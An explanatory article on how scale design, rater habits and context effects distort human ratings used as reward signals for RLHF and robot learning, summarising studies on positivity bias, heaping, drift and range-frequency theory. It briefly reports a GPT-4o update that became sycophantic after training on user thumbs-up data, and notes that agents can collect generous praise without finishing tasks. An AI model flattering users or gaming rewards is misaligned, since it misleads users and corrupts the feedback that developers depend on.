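# How scale design and framing affect human ratings used as reward signals

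## What is an evaluative rating, and how does it become a reward?

An evaluative rating is a number a person gives to show how good or bad a behaviour or answer is. For example, a worker might watch a three-second clip of a robot arm and rate it from 0 to 10, a contractor might score the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer from 0 to 4, and a user of a chat app might press a thumbs-up button. Developers then use these ratings to train the AI system toward behaviour that gets higher ratings. They rely on human judgement mostly where no program can check the result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot have no answer key.

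Most of these scales are bounded, meaning they have a lowest and a highest possible value. The learning algorithm receives only the number the rater picks, which depends on the quality of the behaviour but also on the scale and how the rater uses it.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and reward. The system, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. The total usually gives later rewards less weight. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it, for a stretch of *j* steps, as

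r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γʲ⁻¹rⱼ

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29 today.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in the same state. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) defines it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V is the total reward the agent can expect from state s under its current policy, and Q is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. If an agent can expect 6 from its current state, and 8 if it moves left first, then moving left has an advantage of +2. For a better-trained agent that expects 9 from the same state, a move worth 8 has an advantage of −1.

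In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the usual procedure for language models into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for any answer. Third, they have the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and update the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

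### Three routes from a number to a training signal

The most direct way to turn a rating into a reward is to use the number unchanged. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework from 2009, treats a trainer's feedback as the reward. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), TAMER assumes that the trainer has an internal function that maps each action to −1, 0 or +1. A later version fits a neural network to the feedback and has the agent take the action with the highest predicted value, so even this direct method can place a model between the feedback and the agent's choice of action.

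COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) instead uses the human's number in place of the advantage in its update rule. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced the method, argues that feedback resembles the advantage more than the reward, because trainers praise an action that improves on the agent's recent behavior and stop praising it once it is routine. A positive number makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so shifting the whole scale up or down can change what the agent learns.

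Another route uses the rating as a target for prediction. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a rating as a mapping from a stretch of behaviour to a number in {1, 2, …, 10}. They train the reward model to minimise the average of

(rating − sum of predicted rewards over the stretch)²

The trained model can then score behaviour that nobody has rated. Minimising the squared error trains the model to match the raters' numbers, so if all the raters score two points too high, the model will predict two points too high. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a looser objective, treating ratings such as "good" and "bad" as classes and training the reward model to make the observed class probable.

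The remaining route throws away the size of the number and keeps an ordering or a good/bad label. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers, became preference data this way: Lambert describes taking the highest-rated answer to a prompt and pairing it at random with a lower-rated one. Trainers usually fit such pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

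exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters here. If a rater adds two points to every rating, the order stays the same, which is one reason comparisons avoid some of the problems of scales.

Converting scores into preferences can lose information, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two answers on a five-step scale and then say which they preferred. In their early experiments, preferences computed from the scores made comparatively poor training data. Ties may be part of the reason, because annotators still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score.

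Turning a number into a good/bad label takes more work because someone has to decide where "good" begins. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) introduces a filter for this called STEADY. It assumes that a person's 0-to-10 ratings come from two distributions, one for approval and one for disapproval. It estimates both, then outputs a positive or negative label with a confidence weight.

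### Where ratings and comparisons stand in practice

For language models, comparisons are much more common than ratings. Lambert reports that the common practice is to train on rankings, with ratings often kept as metadata. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, released in 2025, contains over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators.

In these comparisons, annotators chose a number from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"). Scale AI managed the annotation of general, scientific and coding questions, where ratings clustered near −2 and +2. Translated managed the multilingual questions, where ratings clustered near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor trains its staff to give stronger judgements, but they also note that the multilingual questions may have been easier, so the two responses differed less in quality. Much of this information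 about strength never reaches the model, because many trainers reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser.

Newer reward models still produce ratings. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. It reads two answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of model to score every pair of answers to a prompt and aggregates the scores into rewards.

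Ratings also come from users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in combination, but specifically notes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on an even simpler signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Robotics researchers still ask people for numerical ratings, usually of short video clips.

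Much of current reinforcement learning does not use human ratings of each answer. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage, in which a test or a written list of criteria determines the score. Human judgement is still used for qualities these checks do not cover, such as tone and style.

### The parts of a rating scale

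The midpoint of a bounded scale is the average of its two ends. It is 5 on a 0-to-10 scale, but 5.5 on the 1-to-10 scale that Metz and colleagues use, where no rater can choose it.

The neutral point is the value at which a rater regards an item as neither good nor bad. It need not be the midpoint of the scale. For example, a rater who remembers 6 out of 10 as the pass mark at school may well treat 6 as neutral and everything below it as failure.

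A scale's polarity is what its two ends represent. A unipolar scale runs from none to much of one quality, as when 0 means "not helpful at all". A bipolar scale runs from bad through neutral to good. A bipolar question can be paired with numbers that look unipolar. Yu and colleagues asked people to judge whether a robot was doing well or badly, but gave them the numbers 0 to 10. They left out negative numbers because a minus sign would have encouraged people to sort their ratings into positive and negative, which would have given number ratings an unfair advantage over plain good/bad buttons. As a result, nothing in the numbers marked the neutral point.

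Labels are the words attached to the values. In Lambert's example of a 1-to-5 scale, every value has a label: 5 is "excellent", 3 is "okay: acceptable, but nothing special", and 1 is "very poor". *HelpSteer* (2023), the dataset behind the 0-to-4 helpfulness scores, went further and gave its roughly 200 annotators written criteria for each level, with worked examples.

Only a scale with an odd number of steps has a middle option. HelpSteer2-Preference gave annotators no way to rate two answers as equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted to keep them from staying neutral. Ties still occurred in 22% of the samples, where annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out to zero. The researchers dropped those samples from training. Steps can also be unevenly spaced, as in one COACH experiment that used −1, +1 and +4.

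A discrete scale offers separate values, while a continuous scale lets the rater choose any point between the ends, as on a slider. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) had people compare two robot behaviours with a slider instead of simply choosing one. The robots learned significantly better from the slider. People found choosing slightly easier with it, but did not feel that it let them express more.

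Some scales have no fixed ends. In the robot study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants could choose their own number of categories, and they could go down to −1 if a new clip was worse than any they had already given the lowest rating. On a bounded scale, they would have to give the new clip the same rating as the earlier ones.

### Is the step from 3 to 5 as large as the step from 5 to 7?

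The difference between ratings of 7 and 5 is numerically equal to the difference between 5 and 3, but the two may not reflect equal differences in opinion. Yu and colleagues use this example to explain why ratings make awkward rewards. A rating scale is ordinal if only the order of the ratings carries meaning, so that 7 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 3. It is an interval scale if equal steps also stand for equal differences in felt quality.

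The difference matters whenever ratings are added or averaged, which is most of what a reinforcement learning agent does with them. Suppose one policy produces two clips rated 5, and another produces a 3 and a 7. Both average 5, so an agent trained on the ratings has no reason to prefer either. But suppose that for this rater a 3 means "knocked the cup over", a 5 means "fine", and a 7 means "fine, and a little smoother". The drop from 5 to 3 is then much larger than the rise from 5 to 7, so the rater would clearly prefer the first policy, but the average doesn't reflect that preference.

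Simulated raters hide this problem. Metz and colleagues generated their ratings by dividing the range of total reward into ten bins of equal width, which guaranteed equal steps between ratings, but human raters may not space their ratings equally.

### From felt value to number

A simple model holds these pieces together:

rating = g(felt value; scale, wording, other items seen, rater) + noise

The felt value is how good the item seems to the person. The response function g is the partly unconscious rule that person uses to turn a felt value into a number on the scale. Noise covers whatever varies from moment to moment. The idea of a hidden value behind the answers is common. For example, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) assumes that each item has a single utility, which generates both the thumbs ratings and the pairwise comparisons people give.

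In the simplest case the response function is a straight line:

rating = offset + gain × felt value, cut off at the ends of the scale

The offset is how high or low a rater's numbers sit on the scale, and the gain is how widely they spread. Suppose two raters watch three clips and agree that they are worth −2, 0 and +2 on a felt scale where 0 is neutral. Both then rate the clips on a scale from 0 to 10. Rater A has an offset of 5 and a gain of 1, and Rater B has an offset of 7 and a gain of 2.

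| Clip | Felt value (both raters) | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Neutral | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Skilful | +2 | 7 | 10 (cut off from 11) |

Both raters put the clips in the same order and give the clumsy clip the same number. But A rates the neutral clip 5, the midpoint, while B rates it 7, so a rule that calls everything above 5 "good" would count B's neutral clip as a success. A reward model fitted to both raters by squared error would predict 6 for that clip, a rating neither gave. The top of the scale also distorts B's ratings, because B felt two equal steps but reported one of 4 points and one of 3. A fourth clip with a felt value of +3 would get an 8 from A and another 10 from B.

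Real raters are less consistent than these two. Yu and colleagues had 45 online workers rate 100 robot clips from 0 to 10, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. On average, the second rating matched the first exactly 25.2% of the time, fell within one point 58.2% of the time, and fell within two points 77.7% of the time. A separate group of 45, who could only choose "good" or "bad", repeated their rating 76.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 40% within two points on the number scale and 50% on the buttons, so the number ratings were more consistent than their reputation suggests. A rater's offset can also change. Between the two rounds, the average rating moved by more than half a point for 41 of the 45 workers who used the number scale.

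The gaps between people were wider. When people rated with numbers, a typical rater's scores followed a significantly different distribution from those of 84.4% of the others. For people rating with buttons, the figure was 58.1%. They had all watched the same clips, so the differences came from the raters. But the test can't measure how much of the difference was due to offset and gain, and some workers may have thought less of the robot.

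## How do people spread their ratings over a bounded continuous scale?

People usually spread their ratings unevenly. People who train robots tend to give more praise than criticism, and they readily give full marks when the robot clearly succeeds. People who rate their own health from 0 to 100 mostly pick multiples of ten. When people mark a point on a line, even one they have been told to mark, they miss it by a few percent of the line's length.

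### More praise than criticism

Positivity bias is the tendency to place more ratings in the favourable part of the scale than the items warrant. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They could send a reward of any value between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up for positive or down for negative. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive.

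To check whether trainers were positive only because the robot had improved, Thomaz and colleagues looked at the first quarter of each session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. They found that most trainers already leaned positive. Knox and Stone (2012) report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that 16 of the 18 did. They also added up the rewards from 46 trainers in their own earlier experiments, 27 of whom had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car up a hill. For 45 of the 46, the positive rewards outweighed the negative ones.

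Some of the cake-baking trainers said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have stopped giving negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them. Trainers may also have given more positive rewards because they used some of them as hints. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which only makes sense as a hint to use it next. These hints count as positive rewards but aren't judgments of anything the robot has done.

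These counts don't show how positive the rewards should have been. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positivity among the biases developers should expect, and proposes measuring bias by comparing people's feedback with a reference set of items of known quality. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay came close to this in a pilot study reported in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025). They showed 14 people recorded clips of a robot moving a soft toy to a goal, half of them successes and half failures. Participants could press a positive or a negative key as often as they liked during each clip. The average ratio of positive to negative presses was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

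Those ratios probably overstate the bias. One person who presses 2 to 1 in favour and another who presses 2 to 1 against have an average ratio of 1.25, even though together they are balanced. Some of the positive feedback may also be deserved, since a failed attempt can contain good moves. Eggers and colleagues cite stronger evidence of bias from an earlier Tetris experiment, in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing terribly. Such praise does the most harm to an agent that adds up rewards over time, because the agent can collect them without ever finishing the task.

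### The same hundred clips, rated twice

Most of the 90 online workers recruited by Yu and colleagues, however, gave balanced ratings, and only some favoured high values. The study also tested whether people use a scale the same way twice.

The robot's task was to reach for a green button and press it. Its movements came from a partly trained policy, so some were good and some were bad. Each of the 100 clips showed one movement, and together they covered three successful attempts and three failed ones. Every worker rated the whole set twice. Half of the workers used "good" and "bad" buttons, and the other half used numbers. The researchers had first tried the clips on three robotics experts, none of whom noticed the repetition.

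The number raters were as consistent as the button raters only if ratings up to two points apart count as agreement. That is generous on a scale with eleven values, since any rating from 3 to 7 would count as a repeat of 5.

Many workers' ratings also drifted between the first hundred clips and the second. On the number scale, the average rating rose by more than half a point for 25 workers, fell by that much for 16, and stayed about the same for only 4. With the buttons, the share of "good" ratings rose by more than five percentage points for 23 workers, fell by that much for 10, and stayed about the same for 12. Moment-to-moment noise can't easily produce shifts of this size. If a worker's ratings varied at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the averages of two sets of 100 would typically differ by only about 0.3. After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found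 a significant change for 27 of the 45 number raters and 15 of the 45 button raters.

More workers raised their ratings than lowered them the second time, even though the robot did the same things both times. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because the task looked easy and people expected the robot to do well. Another possibility is that workers became more lenient after seeing how badly the robot could do.

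The differences between people were larger still, and they showed up more often on the number scale than with the buttons. Some of that gap is expected, because two workers who would both press "good" for a clip might give it a 7 and a 10.

Yu and colleagues measured how well both kinds of rating correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate, including the advantage of each action, and found no significant difference between the two kinds. This suggests that the extra variation on the number scale isn't all noise, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally good. Workers took about 30 minutes on average with either method.

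### Full marks for success, disagreement about failure

Each clip in that study showed a fragment of an attempt, and it wasn't always obvious how good a single movement was. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a clear right answer. In this study, 36 people scored a robot as it played Set, a card game in which the player looks for three matching cards among twelve. Every card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board had only one correct selection out of 220 possible ones.

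For each of eight boards, the participant first tried to find the set, then saw the solution, and then watched the robot try until it succeeded. A ring or a buzzer indicated whether each selection was right. After every selection, the participant typed a score from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent"). The researchers had scripted the robot's choices, so everyone scored the same 34 selections, 8 right and 26 wrong.

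The right selections received an average rating of 9.87 (standard deviation 0.58), and the wrong ones averaged 4.20 (standard deviation 2.36). The robot was wrong in about three quarters of its attempts, yet the overall average was 5.53, almost exactly the midpoint of 5.5. A developer who looked only at that average would think the ratings were balanced, and might infer that the robot did well about half the time.

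People disagreed about the failures because they gave partial credit for different things. The researchers described each selection by two counts:

- *c* is how many of the chosen cards belonged to the correct set.
- *f* is how many of the four features followed the rules.

They then fitted an equation to each person's scores:

score = a + β_c × c + β_f × f

On average, this rule accounted for 84% of the variance in a person's scores. For nine people only the number of correct cards had a significant effect, for seven only the number of correct features did, and for the other 20 both mattered. The participants' explanations in later interviews matched these patterns. The scores people gave the robot did not depend on how hard they had found the board.

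These differences include how people rank failures, as well as offset and gain. Suppose the robot picks two cards from the correct set, but its selection breaks the rules on all four features. On another board it picks no correct cards but gets three features right. A person who counts cards will prefer the first attempt, and a person who counts features will prefer the second. Shifting or stretching their ratings can't make these two rankings agree.

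Georgiou and colleagues then tested how well neural networks could learn the task from each of the 36 rules. They used the fitted equations to score selections on 10 million random boards, reduced to eight cards each, and trained a separate network on each person's rule to predict the score from the raw cards alone. On new boards, the selection with the highest predicted score was the correct one in 62.9% of cases on average, but individual networks ranged from 3.2% to 100%. An eight-card board has 56 possible selections, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, only slightly less often than the worst network.

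Inconsistent raters can't be the cause, because an equation always gives the same score to the same selection. Knowing machine learning, AI or the game well made no significant difference either, although 36 people is a small sample for detecting one. The result calls for some caution because the networks learned from straight-line equations, not from the participants' own scores. A straight line tends to flatten the jump between a near miss and a success, so some participants' own scores might have trained the networks better than their equations did.

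### Why did so few people hold back the 10?

Survey researchers have often reported the opposite habit, end aversion, in which people are reluctant to use the extreme values of a scale. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) lists it among the known weaknesses of the visual analogue scale, a line with a label at each end on which people mark a point. Raters in the card game nearly always gave successful robots a 10, whereas end aversion would have produced many 8s and 9s.

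The difference may come from what the top of the scale means. In the card game, the robot could do nothing better than find the set, and a ring confirmed when it had. Many health surveys ask people to rate an illness between the "worst imaginable" and "best imaginable" state. Wiedermann and Frick object to such vague labels because they make it hard to compare one person's ratings with another's. The labels also give people a reason to avoid the ends, since most people can imagine something a little better or worse than the case in front of them. This explanation is only a guess, because the two kinds of rating also differ in many other ways.

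Two rating habits lose information at the top of the scale. Some raters give every success a 10, so a quick and tidy success gets the same rating as a clumsy one, and an agent that already succeeds can't learn from the ratings how to improve. Others avoid the ends of the scale, which leaves a narrower range for their judgements. A developer who sees few 10s can't tell from that alone whether the agent did poorly or the raters were saving the 10 for something better.

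### Round numbers

Heaping is the piling up of ratings on a few favoured values, usually round numbers. The clearest figures come from health surveys. Shmueli (2005), in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, analysed over 4,500 ratings that Israelis aged 45 to 75 gave of their own health. Interviewers showed them a card with a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 stood for death and 100 for perfect health, and asked them to say a number aloud. Although the card had a mark for every unit, 89% of the answers ended in 0 and another 9% ended in 5.

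The scale offered 201 values, but most people treated it as if it had about eleven. This limits what a developer gains by replacing a 0-to-10 scale with a 0-to-100 one. This clustering also creates ties, because two people in slightly different health will often both say 70.

Shmueli argues that the simplest explanation, that people round a more exact value to the nearest ten, is incomplete. If rounding were the only cause, round numbers should be equally common all along the scale. Instead, people who answered near the top of the scale made finer distinctions than people who answered near the middle. Between 41 and 50, 98% of the answers were exactly 50. Between 91 and 100, 76% were exactly 100, 15% were 95, and 9% were other numbers such as 92 or 93.

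Shmueli proposes that people judge their health as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which they rate as 50 because it is the midpoint between death and perfect health and also the usual pass mark in Israeli schools. On this account, the response function is S-shaped. A small change in health moves the rating a lot near 50, so people jump from 50 to 60. Near 100, a difference of only a few points reflects a large change in health, so people report it.

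The figures rule out rounding at a constant rate, but people could still be rounding more coarsely in the middle of the scale, perhaps because "middling" health is hard to pin down, while someone in nearly perfect health finds 90 too low and 100 too high. Shmueli suggests repeating the analysis in countries where schools use letter grades. If ratings there also cluster at 50, the pass mark can't be the reason.

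Those figures don't show whether people avoid the end of the scale, either. Three quarters of the people who rated their health above 90 chose 100, which suggests they don't, but that count leaves out anyone who avoided the end by choosing 90.

### Can people hit the point they mean?

One way to prevent heaping is to hide the numbers and let people mark a point on a line. This assumes that raters have a fairly exact position in mind and can find it on the line. Nobody can check the first assumption directly, because there is no independent measure of that position. The second is easy to check by telling people which point to mark.

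García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2022), in *Accuracy and precision of responses to visual analog scales*, asked 33 people to mark ten positions, such as 28 or 69, on an on-screen line labeled only "0" and "100" at its ends. Each person marked each position ten times. They missed by 3.02 units on average, and individual averages ranged from 1.61 to 5.85. Some people's marks for 69 and 72 overlapped so much that a researcher could not have told which position they were aiming for.

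People also tended to mark too far to the left at 16, 28 and 37, and too far to the right at 69 and 72. The bias was weaker near the ends and the middle, where they had a reference point. This pushes moderate ratings away from the middle, so a mildly bad item looks a little worse than the rater intended and a mildly good one a little better.

In a second session, the same people used a line with labelled marks at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Their average error fell to 0.82 units, and the directional pattern disappeared. Everyone did the unmarked line first, so some of this improvement could be practice, but all 33 people improved, most by a lot. When people give opinions instead of aiming at a target, however, they may be drawn to the marks.

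Many websites use a slider, where the user drags a marker that is already on the line. On a visual analogue scale, the user clicks on an empty line instead. Angelike and Reips (2026) compared the two in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*. Each of 222 people placed 13 percentages twice, some on a visual analogue scale and the others on a slider whose marker started at the left, right or centre.

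| Scale | People | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an empty line | 45 | 2.72 |
| Slider starting in the centre | 38 | 3.35 |
| Slider starting at the right | 42 | 3.54 |
| Slider starting at the left | 48 | 3.80 |
| Standard web slider with a large handle, starting in the centre | 49 | 3.88 |

The average error across the sliders was 3.66 points, about one point worse than with the empty line. Each person's errors also varied more with a slider, with a typical spread of 4.34 points compared with 2.44 for the line. Even so, people rated their own accuracy about the same with both. The four sliders did not differ significantly from one another. As in the earlier experiment, people placed the lower values too far to the left, especially 25% and 33%.

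Angelike and Reips disabled a feature of ordinary web sliders that lets users click on the line to move the marker there. Their result therefore shows that clicking works better than dragging, and a slider that allows both might work as well as an empty line. Only 23 of their participants used smartphones, and these participants made larger errors than those on computers (4.77 points against 3.32). Two earlier studies of sliders on phones reached different conclusions about which format is better.

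Sliders can also hide skipped questions, which these averages don't capture. If the marker starts at 50 and a rater leaves it there, the software can't tell whether the rater chose 50 or skipped the question. An empty line avoids this problem because a rater who skips the question leaves no mark.

For most purposes, though, the choice between a line and a slider matters much less than the rater. An error of 3 points out of 100 equals 0.3 on a 0-to-10 scale. The workers in Yu and colleagues' study clicked numbered buttons, where missing the intended value is unlikely. When they rated the same clip again, their rating still differed from their first by more than one point about 42% of the time. Nearly all of these differences must have come from changes in their judgement or in how they used the numbers.

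### Which errors does averaging remove?

Developers often collect several ratings of each item and average them. Whether this helps depends on whether the error is random or systematic. A random error is as likely to be too high as too low, and changes each time. A systematic error leans the same way each time. If a rater's systematic error is *b* and the random part has a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in an average of *n* ratings is

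√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose someone aims for 28 on a line, but their marks land around 25 with a standard deviation of 3. Then the bias *b* is −3 and σ is 3. The typical error is 4.2 for a single mark, 3.2 for the average of nine, and 3.0 for the average of a hundred. With more marks, the average gets closer to 25 rather than the intended 28.

Averaging over more people can cancel out one person's lean if others lean the other way. In the experiment by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, one person's marks on the plain line averaged 4.07 units too far left and another's averaged 1.70 too far right, but the average over everyone was only 0.28 too far left. Averaging does not remove the errors at every point on the line, because most people misplaced some values, such as 28, in the same direction.

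| Error | More ratings from the same person | More people |
|---|---|---|
| A momentary slip | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| One person's habit of rating high or low | Stays | Shrinks if other people's habits balance it |
| A habit most people share, such as positivity bias | Stays | Stays |

The partial-credit rules in the card game are hard to place in this table. If one person counts correct cards and another counts correct features, the average of their scores reflects both rules. That may be a sensible compromise, but it isn't a better estimate of one true value, because the two people were measuring different things. Drift is also hard to place, because a second round of ratings from the same workers would reduce the noise but also include any change in their standards since the first round.

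### Do the same patterns appear in ratings of text?

The evidence so far comes from people who watched robots, rated their own health or marked given points on a line. People rating a chatbot's answers often see no clear success, such as a completed set, and no learner on screen that seems to need encouragement. Marking errors should carry over to any task that uses the same kind of line, but positivity bias and the generous use of full marks might not carry over to chatbot ratings.

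In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people across 75 countries rated language-model answers on a line that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted each mark to a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from raters. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that this was done to avoid anchoring. Because these raters saw no numbers, their ratings may cluster at multiples of ten less than those in Shmueli's surveys did. They may also avoid the top end more than the people who scored the card game, because "Perfect" is a much vaguer standard for an answer than for a hand of cards.

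Positivity bias would be hard to detect in these ratings. Participants scored answers from up to four models at the start of a conversation, then continued with only the model they had rated highest. Later answers therefore came from a model the rater already liked, which would raise the scores even if every rating were fair.

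## Why does the same item get different ratings among different items?

People fit the scale to the items they see or expect to see. A rater who has just watched twenty clumsy robot clips will probably give an ordinary clip a higher number than a rater who has just watched twenty skilful ones, even if both would describe the clip in the same words. In that case, the raters differ in their response function, which is how they turn an impression into a number.

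### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a formal account of this in the 1960s. In his range-frequency theory, a judgement mixes two positions that an item has within its set. Its range position is how far it lies along the way from the worst item to the best. Its rank position is the share of the other items that it beats. For a set of *N* items, with the worst item at rank 1:

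range position = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

rank position = (rank − 1) / (*N* − 1)

judgement = *w* × range position + (1 − *w*) × rank position

Each position lies between 0 and 1, and so does the weight *w*, which sets how much the range counts relative to the rank. The rater then converts the judgement to the rating scale, which means multiplying it by 100 for a 0-to-100 scale, or multiplying it by 6 and adding 1 for a 1-to-7 scale.

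Suppose an item has a value of 60 and *w* is 0.5. Among items worth 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100, its range position is 50/90, or 0.56, and its rank position is 0.75 because it is worth more than three of the four others. The average is 0.65, so the rater gives it about 65. Among items worth 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100, its range position is 10/50, or 0.2, and its rank position is 0.25 because it is worth more than one of the four others. The average is 0.225, so the rater gives it 22.5.

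| Value of the item | Rating in the first set | Rating in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 18 | – |
| 30 | 36 | – |
| 50 | – | 0 |
| 60 | 65 | 22.5 |
| 80 | – | 55 |
| 90 | – | 77.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

An item's rating can change even if the best and worst items stay the same. When the other items are 10, 70, 80 and 100, the item's range position is still 0.56, but it now ranks above only the worst item, so its rating drops from 65 to 40. The theory's name includes "frequency" because an item's rank depends on how often better and worse items appear.

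Psychologists have found context effects of this kind in ratings of lifted weights, the size of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. Even ratings of how large a number is depend on the other numbers in the set. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a task closer to grading an AI system's work. People rated the overall performance of imaginary students from one or two exam scores, while the researchers varied how the scores were distributed. As they state the theory, the other items change the response function, which converts a felt value into a rating, but don't change the felt value itself.

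*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, describes two experiments in which changing how often "blue" items appeared shifted which colours people called blue. Range-frequency theory could predict the size and timing of the shift, but so could a rival account. The researchers then had people judge only how similar the colours were, without categorising them. These judgements also changed when 90% of the colours came from one category instead of half. If context changes how alike two things look, part of the effect happens before the rater chooses a number, so adjusting the numbers afterwards can't fully undo it. It is an open question whether this holds for something like the quality of an essay.

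### What happens when every item is good, or every item is bad?

If only rank mattered (*w* = 0) and there were no ties, the average rating of every set would be the midpoint of the scale, however good or bad its items were. McDougall, Reppa and Taylor (2022), in *Nudge and bias in subjective ratings*, tested a similar idea on icons, the small pictures on screens, signs and equipment. They expected people to assume they were seeing the full variety of icons, and therefore to use the whole scale even when every icon was appealing or every icon was ugly.

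They ran six experiments with 444 people in total, mostly psychology students. In each experiment, people rated 180 icons on one characteristic from 1 to 7. The researchers had sorted the icons beforehand using ratings from pilot groups of 6 to 14 people. One group saw the 60 highest-rated icons first, then the 60 lowest, then 60 from the middle. Another group saw the lowest first, then the highest, then the same middle 60. A third group saw all 180 in random order. Nobody told the participants that the icons came in blocks.

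The expectation held for some characteristics but not for others:

| Characteristic | First 60 icons: did the all-high and all-low groups give different ratings? |
|---|---|
| Visual appeal | No significant difference |
| Visual complexity | No significant difference |
| Valence (does the icon refer to something pleasant or unpleasant?) | Yes |
| Feelings (does it cheer you up or depress you?) | Yes |
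| Concreteness (does it show real things?) | Yes, but the all-high group rated its icons no higher than the random group rated its mixture |
| Semantic distance (does the picture fit its intended meaning?) | Yes |

For appeal and complexity, McDougall and colleagues report an average rating of about 4 in both groups, instead of the 6 they would have expected for the high icons and the 2 for the low ones. The 6 is too high for appeal, because their pilot raters, who saw a varied collection of 300 icons, gave the appealing ones an average of 4.73 and the unappealing ones 1.66. Compared with those pilot ratings, the appealing icons lost less than a point from being shown together, while the unappealing ones gained more than two. The groups were also small (19 people started with the unappealing icons), so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them, but it is unlikely to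 have missed one of three points.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that context matters when people judge what they see, and much less when they draw on meanings they have already learned. A tsunami icon refers to something bad whatever icons surround it, but people have no fixed reference for how intricate or attractive a drawing is, so they compare it with the drawings around it. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them and ask for replication. A significant difference between the groups also doesn't rule out a context effect, because the groups would still differ if context had moved the ratings halfway toward the midpoint.

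Ratings of AI output probably include both sorts of judgement. A wrong date in a chatbot's answer is like the tsunami icon, since a rater who knows the right date can mark the answer down without seeing others. Tone, layout and smoothness of movement are more like visual appeal. If so, context should distort ratings most for qualities that automatic checks don't cover, which are the ones developers most need people to rate.

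### A prank and a war crime

A rater who sees only one item has to compare it with something from memory. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) reports nine experiments in which people judged how immoral it was to humiliate someone with a prank and to commit an internationally recognised war crime involving murder. On ordinary labelled scales, the researchers could readily get people to rate the prank as immoral as the war crime, or more so.

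Presumably none of these people would defend that ranking. Chituc (2025) explains the result by analogy with everyday adjectives. Someone who says they have a small house and a big dog isn't claiming that the dog is larger than the house. Similarly, a person who reads only about the prank may find it very bad compared with other pranks, while a person who reads only about the war crime may compare it with other atrocities.

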